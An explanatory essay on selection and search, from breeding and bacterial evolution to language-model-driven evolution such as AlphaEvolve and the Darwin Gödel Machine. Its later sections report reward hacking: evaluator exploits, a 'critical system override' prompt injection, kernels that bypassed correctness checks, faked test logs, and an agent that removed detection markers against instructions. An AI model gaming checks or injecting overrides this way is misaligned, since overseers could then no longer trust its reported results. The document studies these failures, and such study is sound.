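A written description is an easier way to state some goals than a formula. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, use one to search through simulations such as Lenia, the continuous relative of the Game of Life. Their system, ASAL, relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and a picture gets numbers similar to those of a phrase that describes it. The score of a simulation with settings *θ* is:

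score(*θ*) = ⟨*I*(*θ*), *W*⟩

*W* is CLIP's list for the written prompt, and *I*(*θ*) is its list for a picture of the simulation after a set number of steps. The brackets mean that the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which gives a high number when the lists are similar. An evolutionary search then varies *θ*, trying 16 settings in each of 10,000 generations, so every prompt takes 160,000 simulations.

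Kumar and colleagues found good matches for many prompts in Lenia, in simulated flocks and in Particle Life, where several kinds of particle attract or repel one another. Particle Life needed at least 1,000 particles to produce "a caterpillar", for example. They judged the matches by eye and give no success rate. They suspect that most failures occurred because the simulation could not produce what the prompt described, not because the search missed it.

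The score in these searches is based on one picture from one starting state. A pattern that looks like a caterpillar in that picture gets full credit even if it never moves like one, just as Wolfram's rules could produce balanced colours at step 50 and lose the balance at step 51.

Kumar and colleagues also optimized neural cellular automata, whose update rules are small neural networks, to match a sequence of prompts at different times. They used gradient descent instead of evolution. With the prompts "one cell" followed by "two cells", they report a rule that makes cells replicate. A sequence constrains the result more than a single prompt does, but the score still only measures how well the images match the text, so a second cell that formed separately from the background could score as well as one produced when the first cell divided.

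ASAL can also search without a prompt. Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in the Game of Life's family by how different each new picture was from the rule's earlier ones. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, a group of about 13,000 rules. In another experiment, they searched for sets of simulations that differed as much as possible from one another. Measuring the differences with CLIP or another image model produced variety that looked more meaningful to people than comparing pixels did. The image models guided the search towards differences people notice, without specifying a target.

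In later systems, the designers have less control over the target. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a second model proposes new prompts and ASAL searches for simulations that match them. A good match shows that the search produced what the model proposed, which may not be what the researchers would have chosen. Berdica and colleagues' 2026 system evolves worlds of competing neural networks. Like ASAL, it uses an image model, but it has no target and only rewards being different.

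### Models in place of human choosers

People choose slowly and get tired. Picbreeder dealt with this by spreading the work over many users. Earle and colleagues tried replacing the users with vision-language models, which looked at the images, chose parents, published results and rated one another's work. The researchers required 20 generations per session because the models otherwise tended to publish quickly and stop.

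To measure visual variety, Earle and colleagues chose 100 representative images and calculated how large a region around each one was needed to cover the whole collection. The result was 0.614 when a model made the choices and 0.610 when every choice was random, a difference well within the variation between runs. The models did somewhat better than chance at producing recognisable objects, but the researchers still considered the human collection more evocative and more diverse.

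Making a quarter of the choices random raised visual variety to 0.638. Giving the models a pool of 1,000 different personalities raised it to 0.665, with no loss of quality on the researchers' automatic measures. But when the researchers looked at the pictures, they found that nondescript and noisy images had spread through the collection. They suspect some of these were adversarial, meaning they exploited quirks in how the models interpret images.

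## Breeding, laboratory evolution and the history of life

Animal breeders do much the same job as the designers of an evolutionary search. They decide which animals reproduce and hope the offspring turn out as they wanted. They also have a mathematical theory that predicts much of what selection will do to a population, including some changes that nobody selected for.

### The breeder's equation

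For a single trait, the prediction is:

*R* = *h*<sup>2</sup> × *S*

*S* is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. Heritability, *h*<sup>2</sup>, is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from the added-up effects of genes, which parents pass on in a predictable way. *R* is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Suppose chicken breeders choose parents that are 10 eggs better than average over 90 days of laying, judging cocks by their female relatives. If the heritability is 0.3, the next generation will lay about 3 more eggs than the last over the same period.

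For several traits at once, the equation becomes:

Δ*z* = *G* × *β*

Δ*z* lists the changes in the trait averages, and *β* lists the strength of selection on each trait with the others held fixed. *G* is a table of each trait's genetic variance and the genetic covariance between each pair of traits. If a covariance is negative, genes that raise one trait tend to lower the other.

*Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production* describes an experiment in which researchers selected one line of hens for the number of eggs laid in the first 90 days and another for heavier eggs. In an example with invented numbers, breeders select only for egg number. The genetic variance is 30 for egg number and 8 for egg weight in grams, and the covariance is −6. The total variance in egg number is 100, so choosing parents 10 eggs above average gives a selection strength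 of 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1.

- Change in egg number: 30 × 0.1 = 3 more eggs.
- Change in egg weight: −6 × 0.1 = 0.6 grams lighter.

If the table stays the same for five generations, the hens will lay 15 more eggs, and their eggs will all be 3 grams lighter, although nobody selected for small eggs. The breeders can keep egg weight constant by also selecting for it with a strength of 0.075, which adds 8 × 0.075 = 0.6 grams per generation and cancels the loss. Egg number then rises by only 3 − 6 × 0.075 = 2.55 eggs per generation, and the breeders have to select more strictly overall.

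The breeder's equation makes the side effects of selection look much less like the random draw that the counting argument assumes. Breeders can estimate the direction of these effects in advance by comparing relatives, and then correct for them. But this works only for traits that somebody has measured, and the genetic correlations between traits change as selection continues.

### Choosing hens or choosing cages

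The simple equation also assumes that a hen's yield depends only on her own genes. In a shared cage it depends on her neighbours too, because hens can peck one another to death. Suppose nine hens share a cage, and a gene makes its carrier lay 10 more eggs but bully her neighbours so badly that each of the other eight lays 2 fewer. The carrier is the best layer in the cage, but the cage lays 6 fewer eggs in total. Breeding from the best individual hens spreads the gene, while breeding from the best cages removes it.

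In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) describes a selection experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. He housed each father's daughters together and kept or rejected the whole family based on how the group performed. The cages held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. Because the hens in a cage were related, genes for bullying harmed the families that carried them.

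Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, largely because far more hens survived. Muir had selected for a result without specifying how the hens' genes should produce it, and in this case the result was very close to what he wanted.

Muir compared the line bred from the best cages with an unselected control line in one-bird cages, not with a line bred from the best layer in each cage, as popular accounts often say. Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, later compared the group-selected hens with that control line and a commercial strain, in both single and 12-hen cages. This is a better test of the effect of shared cages, but the commercial strain had a different ancestry, so its differences from the group-selected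 hens may not be due only to the way each was selected.

*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment in which researchers selected two lines of Japanese quail for weight at six weeks while limiting the birds' access to food. In one line, they considered only the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight. In the other, they also counted the effect on its companions' weight. Over 23 cycles of selection, weight in the second line rose by an average of 0.52 grams per hatch. In the first line, weight did not increase even though it was the trait being selected for, and mortality rose. Selection in that line had favoured birds whose genes increased their own weight but reduced their companions' weight, and the two effects cancelled out.

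### Small populations and cannibal beetles

In the 1970s Michael Wade bred flour beetles in groups, founding new groups from the largest populations in one treatment and from the smallest in another. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds the groups selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small populations averaged 20. Populations that Wade did not select as groups also shrank, from more than 200 adults to about 50.

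Flour beetles eat the eggs and young of their own species, and the lines selected for small populations became more cannibalistic. Restrained breeding was another possible result. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards had proposed in the 1960s that selection between groups could make animals limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their food. Both cannibalism and restrained breeding produce a small population, so counting the adults does not show which one evolved.

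Some ways of keeping a population small, however, are easier for selection to produce than others. Selection within each group already favours cannibalism, because a beetle that eats its neighbours' young gets a meal and removes competitors. It works against laying fewer eggs, because a beetle that does so leaves fewer offspring than its neighbours. Wade's selection for small groups could therefore succeed more easily through cannibalism than through restraint. This explains the outcome better than counting all the ways in which a population might be small.

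Wade got the small populations he selected for, so the result was a mismatch only for someone who wanted restraint. A breeder who wanted restraint would have to measure egg-laying and cannibalism separately, or make restraint benefit the individual. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists conditions that strengthen selection between groups: small groups of close relatives, few migrants, and no breeding from the survivors of failed groups. These conditions are thought to be rare in nature, but breeders can impose them, as Muir partly did by housing sisters together and rejecting whole families.

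### The tame foxes

In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began selecting farmed silver foxes for tameness to find out whether tameness alone could produce the other features of domestic animals. *Human Social Evolution* describes the test, in which experimenters watched how each fox reacted to a gloved hand. Most foxes were aggressive, fearful or both. In each generation, the researchers bred from about the tamest 10%.

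After several generations, the foxes sought out human contact. Researchers also reported floppy ears, curly tails, shorter legs and snouts, new coat patterns and a longer mating season. *Being a Dog* reports that the tame foxes had much less cortisol, a stress hormone. According to *The domestication of the larynx*, some of the traits that nobody had selected for appeared within six generations, and a similar experiment with wild-caught rats also produced unselected changes. The paper concludes that selection for tameness is enough to start domestication and that the other traits follow as by-products.

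Belyaev had predicted these changes, but researchers later disputed whether selection for tameness caused them. The foxes he started with were already farm-bred. *Fear and Foxes* uses DNA to trace their ancestry to Canada, where fur farmers on Prince Edward Island had bred foxes with beautiful fur that could reproduce in captivity. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* points out that farmed foxes had some of the supposed by-products before the experiment began. A separate line that the Russian researchers selected for aggression also had some of them.

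The aggressive line is the most telling evidence, because a trait that appears whether foxes are selected for tameness or aggression needs another explanation. Life in cages may be one, because it favours animals that can breed there whatever the experimenters select. But according to the same critique, the traits do seem stronger in the tame foxes, so selection for tameness may have increased them without creating them.

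Even a trait that changes only in the tame line need not share genes with tameness. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* makes this point about domestication experiments in general. A gene for white spots can spread because it happens to be close to a gene for tameness on the same chromosome, or because a few tame founders happened to be spotted. The first case would appear in the breeder's equation as a genetic covariance, which could fade as generations of breeding reshuffle the genes. Researchers need several separately selected lines and unselected controls to tell these causes apart, because a single line of foxes gives only one outcome.

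### You get what you screen for

Chemists use the same approach on single molecules. In directed evolution, they make many mutated copies of the gene for an enzyme, put them into bacteria, test the enzymes the bacteria produce, and start the next round with the gene for the best enzyme. Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, began with subtilisin, an enzyme that cuts up proteins in water. She wanted a version that worked in dimethylformamide, a solvent that greatly reduces the enzyme's activity. After three rounds, she had a variant with ten mutations that was 256 times as active as the original in a mixture with a large share of the solvent.

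A maxim in the field is "you get what you screen for". One reason is that most mutations that affect an enzyme's stability make it less stable. If chemists test only its activity at room temperature, they may get an enzyme that works faster but falls apart when heated. This can happen even if the test doesn't reward instability, because random mutations that reduce stability can accumulate when stability isn't tested.

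The real reaction may also be slow or expensive to measure in thousands of samples, so chemists often replace the target molecule with a similar one that changes colour when the enzyme acts on it. The colour is a proxy for the enzyme's activity with the real target, and that activity may improve less than its activity with the substitute. Chemists can limit this problem by testing the best few candidates on the real reaction before each new round.

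Directed evolution also begins very close to the goal. Arnold started with an enzyme that already catalysed the reaction she wanted, but in a different liquid from the one she needed, and she could repeat her test as often as she liked. Her success shows that selection can reliably improve a measurable property of a molecule that already works. It does not show that selection would find the enzyme from a random sequence.

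### Twelve populations of bacteria

To find out how often selection produces the same outcome, researchers have to run it several times from the same start. Richard Lenski, who also led the Avida experiment on the EQU function, has done this with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* since 1988. He founded 12 populations from a single clone and fed them all the sugar glucose. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, describes the routine. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. This growth takes log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 6.6, generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

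Nobody scores the bacteria, so fitness is implicit, as in Tierra and Avida. The table below combines Blount's account with figures from *What is adaptation by natural selection?* and *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), a review of such experiments.

| Feature | Result across the 12 populations |
|---|---|
| Fitness on glucose | Up about 70% after 50,000 generations; typical pairs differ by a few percent |
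| Growth and size | Faster growth and larger cells in all 12 |
| Genes that mutated | Many in common, at least three of them in all 12 |
| Exact mutations | Rarely the same |
| Mutation rate | Much higher in half the populations |
| Growth on citrate with oxygen present | Evolved in one |

Populations with similar fitness on glucose did not have similar fitness on other sugars. After 2,000 generations, changes in fitness on maltose and lactose varied about a hundred times as much between populations as changes on glucose. The robots that fetch red balls raise the same problem.

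Further selection could remove much of the difference. Travisano and colleagues took one clone from each population after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew them on maltose for 1,000 generations. Their fitness on maltose varied widely at first but quickly converged. Selecting in a new condition therefore made the populations' fitness more alike in that condition, but did not ensure that it would be alike on other untested foods.

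### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

The liquid in Lenski's flasks also contains citrate, at about 12 times the concentration of glucose. The citrate comes from an old laboratory recipe and was not meant as a challenge to the bacteria. *E. coli* can digest citrate once it is inside the cell, but normally cannot take it in when oxygen is present. A population that could take it in with oxygen present would have a large food supply to itself.

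In January 2003 one flask was unusually cloudy. The researchers suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from a frozen sample. The new culture also became cloudy, and tests showed that its bacteria were descended from the original clone and could now grow on citrate. The ability had first appeared, in a weak form, after about 31,000 generations.

There were two likely explanations for why it had taken so long. A single extremely rare mutation might have been enough, in which case it could have happened in any population at any time. Or earlier mutations might have prepared the way, in which case the ability should evolve more readily from later ancestors than from early ones. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by replaying the population's history:

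1. They revived bacteria frozen at different points in the history of the population.
2. They grew new populations from these bacteria under conditions in which any citrate users would show themselves.
3. They compared how often citrate use evolved from each starting point.

No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Citrate use evolved again only from clones taken at generation 20,000 or later, and even then very rarely. The result supports the explanation that earlier mutations had made the ability easier to evolve.

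Later work identified the mutation that switched this ability on. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. The mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put a copy of the gene next to a switch that is active in oxygen. The ability was weak at first, and further copies strengthened it. An existing gene had gained a new use, much as the first EQU programs in Avida reused instructions that had evolved for simpler functions.

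Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the ability to use citrate would have been slightly useful even to the original ancestor. But early in the experiment, mutations that improved growth on glucose gave far larger advantages, so a weak citrate user would have been outcompeted. Some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful. It became slightly useful again only after further changes, which *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* links to bacteria that had adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. By then, large improvements on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

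Researchers dispute whether citrate use is hard to evolve. Other researchers have obtained citrate users much more readily than Lenski did by selecting for the ability directly and for longer, instead of moving the bacteria to fresh glucose every day. Two of them, Minnich and Hovde, object to the usual reading of Lenski's result as evidence for contingency in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025).

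Both sets of results can be right, because they come from different searches. Citrate use is harder to evolve when bacteria compete mainly for glucose than when citrate is their main food. One success in 12 populations also gives only a rough rate, even for Lenski's own conditions. The true chance per population, over a run of this length, could plausibly be from below 1% to more than a third.

### Gould and Conway Morris

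The idea of replaying evolution comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the history of life, letting it run again and comparing the result with the original. He doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again". He argued that each step depends on what came before, so a small early change can lead to a very different outcome.

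In their review, Blount and colleagues separate two claims in this argument. The first is that evolution from identical starts can lead to different outcomes, because mutations and other accidents differ. The second is that an outcome depends on the particular history before it. An outcome can depend heavily on its history and still be repeatable. If mutation B helps only after mutation A, and A nearly always comes first, then B depends on history but is easy to predict.

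Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, takes nearly the opposite view from Gould's. In his words, "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Physics and geometry limit the number of good ways to fly, see or catch prey, so separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same ones. In *Evolution* (2010), he cites the rotating motor that drives the tails of some microbes, which evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another major group of single-celled organisms. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals. Several unrelated groups of plants have evolved pitchers that trap insects in poor, waterlogged soils.

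Like the collected stories of unintended solutions, such a list does not show how common the outcome is, because nobody knows how many lineages faced the same problem and did not evolve the same solution. Blount and colleagues note that it would be just as easy to list adaptations that evolved only once, such as those of elephants, chameleons and octopuses. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and its ecosystems produced kiwis, moas and flightless parrots rather than close copies of mammals found elsewhere.

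Whether two species count as convergent also depends on how closely one compares them. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs inside dead wood and dig them out. A woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, while an aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long thin finger. They have converged on a way of feeding without evolving the same anatomy. Their earlier histories limited what selection could produce, because each inherited different body parts from its ancestors, such as the bird's beak and the primate's fingers.

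### Function, trait or gene

Laboratory experiments show the same distinction. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species. Populations that started out the same usually improved in similar ways, but they differed more in individual traits than in overall fitness, and more still in their genes. Exceptions included experiments in which the same genes mutated but the traits differed.

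Evolution looks more repeatable when researchers compare whole genes than when they compare exact mutations. In Lenski's populations, mutations often occurred at different positions within the same genes. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, surveys animals, plants and yeasts and reports that similar traits had often evolved through separate mutations in the same genes. This does not prove that few other genes could have produced these traits, because researchers often look first at genes that earlier studies have linked to a trait.

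Newer experiments show that evolution in the same population can be both repeatable and dependent on history. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) found that separate populations of bacteria evolved in strikingly similar ways. Many mutations were useful only after particular earlier ones, but they often arose in the same order in different populations. By contrast, *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) found that bacteria with different genetic backgrounds adapted to heat differently, in both their traits and their genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found traces of earlier history in the viruses' genes but not in their traits.

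The most consistent pattern in Blount and colleagues' review is that close relatives tend to evolve alike. They share genes and ways of developing, so the same changes can arise easily in both. The more two lineages have diverged, the less likely selection is to lead them to the same solution. Convergence between close relatives is therefore weak evidence that only one solution exists, because their shared ancestry may have limited both to the same few options.

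How well the counting argument applies therefore depends on how specific the designer's intention is. A designer can often expect every run to produce high fitness in the tested environment, but has much less reason to expect a particular gene, mechanism or response to an untested food. Premise 2, that many different systems score well, holds at these finer levels in many of the experiments. But particular genes change repeatedly, so the outcomes are far from a random sample of everything that would have worked.

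### Intelligence and the observers who find it

Natural selection produced human beings, although it had no goal and did not favour intelligence for its own sake. No laboratory has reproduced this outcome by selection alone. Human evolution shows that selection acting on simple beginnings can produce general intelligence, but it does not show how likely that outcome was.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain why in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They compare the possibility that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. In either case, every civilisation that asks how often intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on their own planet, since otherwise nobody would be there to ask. This is an observation selection effect, in which the observers' origin guarantees part of what they observe.

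How much we can still infer from our existence alone depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand are created in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and learn that your room is one of the first ten.

- **The self-sampling assumption** tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.
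- **The self-indication assumption** adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number cancels this advantage, and the two end up equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption, if the group consists of intelligent beings that evolved, our existence doesn't indicate whether intelligence evolves easily or only rarely. We then have to look for evidence that the selection effect did not guarantee we would find.

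Other clever animals provide some evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved on other branches. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools separately from us. Crows and elephants also developed impressive mental abilities on their own branches. This makes it less likely that the path from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals needed extraordinary luck.

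The evidence from these animals does not show how likely the stages before and after that path were. They all inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, so the origin of nerve cells could still have been a fluke. None of the species other than humans reached human-level intelligence, and their brains may work in ways that could not easily be extended that far. Humans may also have prevented rivals from evolving by taking over territory, so the absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is not strong evidence that the last stage was hard.

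The timing of evolution is also evidence about how many unlikely steps intelligence required. Suppose it required *n* steps in sequence, each of which would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Among the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, the chance that they are finished within a fraction *f* of that period is about *f*<sup>*n*</sup>. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so *f* is about 0.8. With seven steps, about 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as ours did. With a hundred, fewer than one in a billion would have.

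Our history therefore probably did not contain hundreds of such steps, although it could have contained a few extremely unlikely ones. The method also cannot detect a certain kind of trap. If nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first type to appear usually takes over and cannot develop into anything more intelligent, then most planets will get stuck, and the few that don't will have histories with ordinary timing.

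## Evolutionary search driven by language models

In nature, mutations arise regardless of whether they help, and the same is true in most of the searches described so far. In a newer kind of search, a language model writes the variants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this approach to *Evolution through Large Models*, in which Joel Lehman, a co-inventor of novelty search, and others used models trained on code to mutate programs.

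The model has been trained on a lot of human-written code and can follow instructions, so the designers' wishes can influence the search without being part of the score.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Users supply a description of the problem in words, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score. The search then repeats four steps:

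1. It takes high-scoring programs from an archive and puts them into a prompt with the user's instructions.
2. Language models write changes to these programs.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each changed program.
4. Good programs join the archive and can appear in later prompts.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the archive preserves variety through methods such as MAP-Elites or separate populations called islands. Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also reports a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, which improved on one from 1969.

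A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's chips. It became generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an update to the Google Cloud announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). One of the open-source versions, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

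### What the language model contributes

A random change to one character of a working program usually breaks it, whereas a language model's changes usually make sense as code and draw on knowledge of what people have used similar code for. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and some of their experiments show how much this knowledge matters.

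In one task, AlphaEvolve had to find the function that gives the extreme value in a classical inequality. Mathematicians had already proved that this function is a bell curve, and AlphaEvolve proposed one immediately or within two rounds. An ordinary optimiser would have approximated the curve point by point without identifying it as a bell curve.

Another task was to build the smallest possible set with a certain geometric property in a space of *q*<sup>2</sup> points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out about *q* log *q* points. The researchers then said in the prompt that a set could leave out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points, and AlphaEvolve found such sets. If *q* is 10,201 and we ignore constant factors, that means leaving out about a million points instead of 94,000. The hint changed which candidates the model wrote, but not how they were scored.

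Sometimes the model's proposals matter more than selection does. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) compares evolutionary searches with asking the model for fresh programs, giving both the same token budget. Evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, so for most of these tasks, what the search can find depends mainly on what the model tends to write. Evolution won the other three by 23–28%, and all three involved the same geometry problem, in which editing an already good program kept improving the result.

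### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, mostly evolved programs that search for a mathematical object instead of programs that construct it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can lead to millions of fast trials.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives the tally:

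| Result compared with the best known | Problems |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 23 |
| Equal | 36 |
| Worse | 8 |

One of the improvements was a set of 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid in which no three points form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 and suspected that 112 was possible, but months of attempts had not produced one. AlphaEvolve found it in a few days, after the researchers using it supplied a hint that the best arrangement was probably nearly symmetric, with most points close to the edge.

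In another case, the researchers believed they knew exactly which values satisfied a certain inequality about polynomials, and they used AlphaEvolve to confirm this. The results contradicted their belief, and they realised that they had overlooked a condition in the problem. They conjectured two inequalities from the results, and another mathematician later proved both.

### Loopholes in the evaluators

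AlphaEvolve also exploited faulty evaluators. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, it could propose any mathematical function. The evaluator estimated areas under curves by sampling a limited number of points, so its estimate for a sufficiently jagged function could be very different from the true area. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that earned impossibly high scores. For related problems, the researchers allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which made the evaluator much harder to exploit in this way.

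For another problem they compared a fast evaluator, which let some false solutions through because it rounded numbers, with a slower one that used exact fractions. An exact evaluator rejects such false solutions, but the search can test fewer candidates in the same time.

Evaluators that contained language models were harder to fix. In a guessing game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden function and could pay to question a cheap language model that knew it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but the best programs worded their questions so that its answers revealed the formula. The researchers then limited the model to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This worked better, although the model often answered wrongly.

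The strangest case was a logic puzzle in which three guards stand in front of three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door.

AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. But cheap language models played the guards and often got its convoluted questions wrong, so it averaged only $83. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs used prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model abandon its instructions. The program that finally averaged $110 sent the guard a message with the words "critical system override" and an instruction to answer truthfully.

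The evaluator scored the intended solution lower than the trick, so selection favored the trick even after the search had found the intended solution.

The researchers also tried a problem in which they requested more in the prompt than they measured with the score. They requested a way to cover part of an *n*-by-*n* grid with as few rectangles as possible, and specified that the method had to work for every *n*. But they scored programs only on values of *n* that were perfect squares, such as 16 and 25, so performance on other sizes did not affect selection. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for all perfect squares, while the program whose results they plotted did well on some of the remaining sizes and badly on others.

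Georgiev and colleagues do not say how many of the 67 problems involved exploits, so their trial gives a success rate but no exploit rate.

### Sakana's CUDA kernels

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary system for writing CUDA kernels, the small programs that do arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels did not do the whole computation, and the company acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check.

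*Kevin* (2025) describes a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, the collection of tasks that Sakana used:

1. The test runs a trusted program, which writes the correct answers into a block of memory.
2. It then runs the new kernel, which gets the same block for its own output.
3. The kernel computes only part of the output, and the old answers are still there for the rest.
4. The check finds correct answers everywhere, and the timer records a very fast kernel.

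The remedy is to run the new kernel first, before there are any correct answers in memory.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) retested the kernels that Sakana had released. The median speed-up fell from 1.13 to 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than the code it was meant to replace. The number of tasks counted as successes fell from 63 to 22. Sakana's original test scripts were not public, so the flaw may not explain the whole drop. When *EvoEngineer* reran Sakana's method with the flaw fixed, the median speed-up was 1.10, so the method worked but its typical gains were modest.

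*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes a stricter benchmark that Sakana's researchers built later. It gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The same problem occurs outside evolutionary search. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning got a fake 18-fold speed-up by exploiting the timer.

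### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let such agents evolve by rewriting that code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help, but Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

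The search begins with one agent. In each round, the search picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code, while the language model stays the same throughout. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search did worse without the archive or when the original agent wrote all the changes. Some of the improvements, such as better editing tools, also helped with other language models and other tasks, so the agents had not merely adapted to the test questions.

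But the agents sometimes faked the use of tools. For example, an agent could write a log of successful software tests that it had never run, then treat the log as real. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search to reduce this behaviour, using a check that looked for special markers in the agents' logs. In one run an agent removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to, so the check had nothing to detect and reported success. GenProg's deletion of the file of correct answers had the same effect, but GenProg had no instruction to leave the file alone.

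*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports another problem with this method. When its researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve agents for writing secure code, the system repeatedly produced agents whose code contained statistics about crashes in the selection tasks. The researchers' own search once reported perfect scores on 30 tasks for which the original agent's combined score was 46.7, but none of the gain in security carried over to other tasks. The scores came from running the code, so a more realistic test of the same tasks would not have helped. The researchers recommend judging security on tasks that the search doesn't use.

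The Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Newer systems such as Hyperagents also let agents change the procedure that makes the improvements. This gives designers more to protect, because anything an agent can edit may become a way to raise its score.

### Competing programs in Core War

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, run in the memory of one simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others. Any warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including another warrior's code.

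The researchers first ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of the human ones and beat or tied with 96.3%. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, because each had adapted to the one opponent it evolved against.

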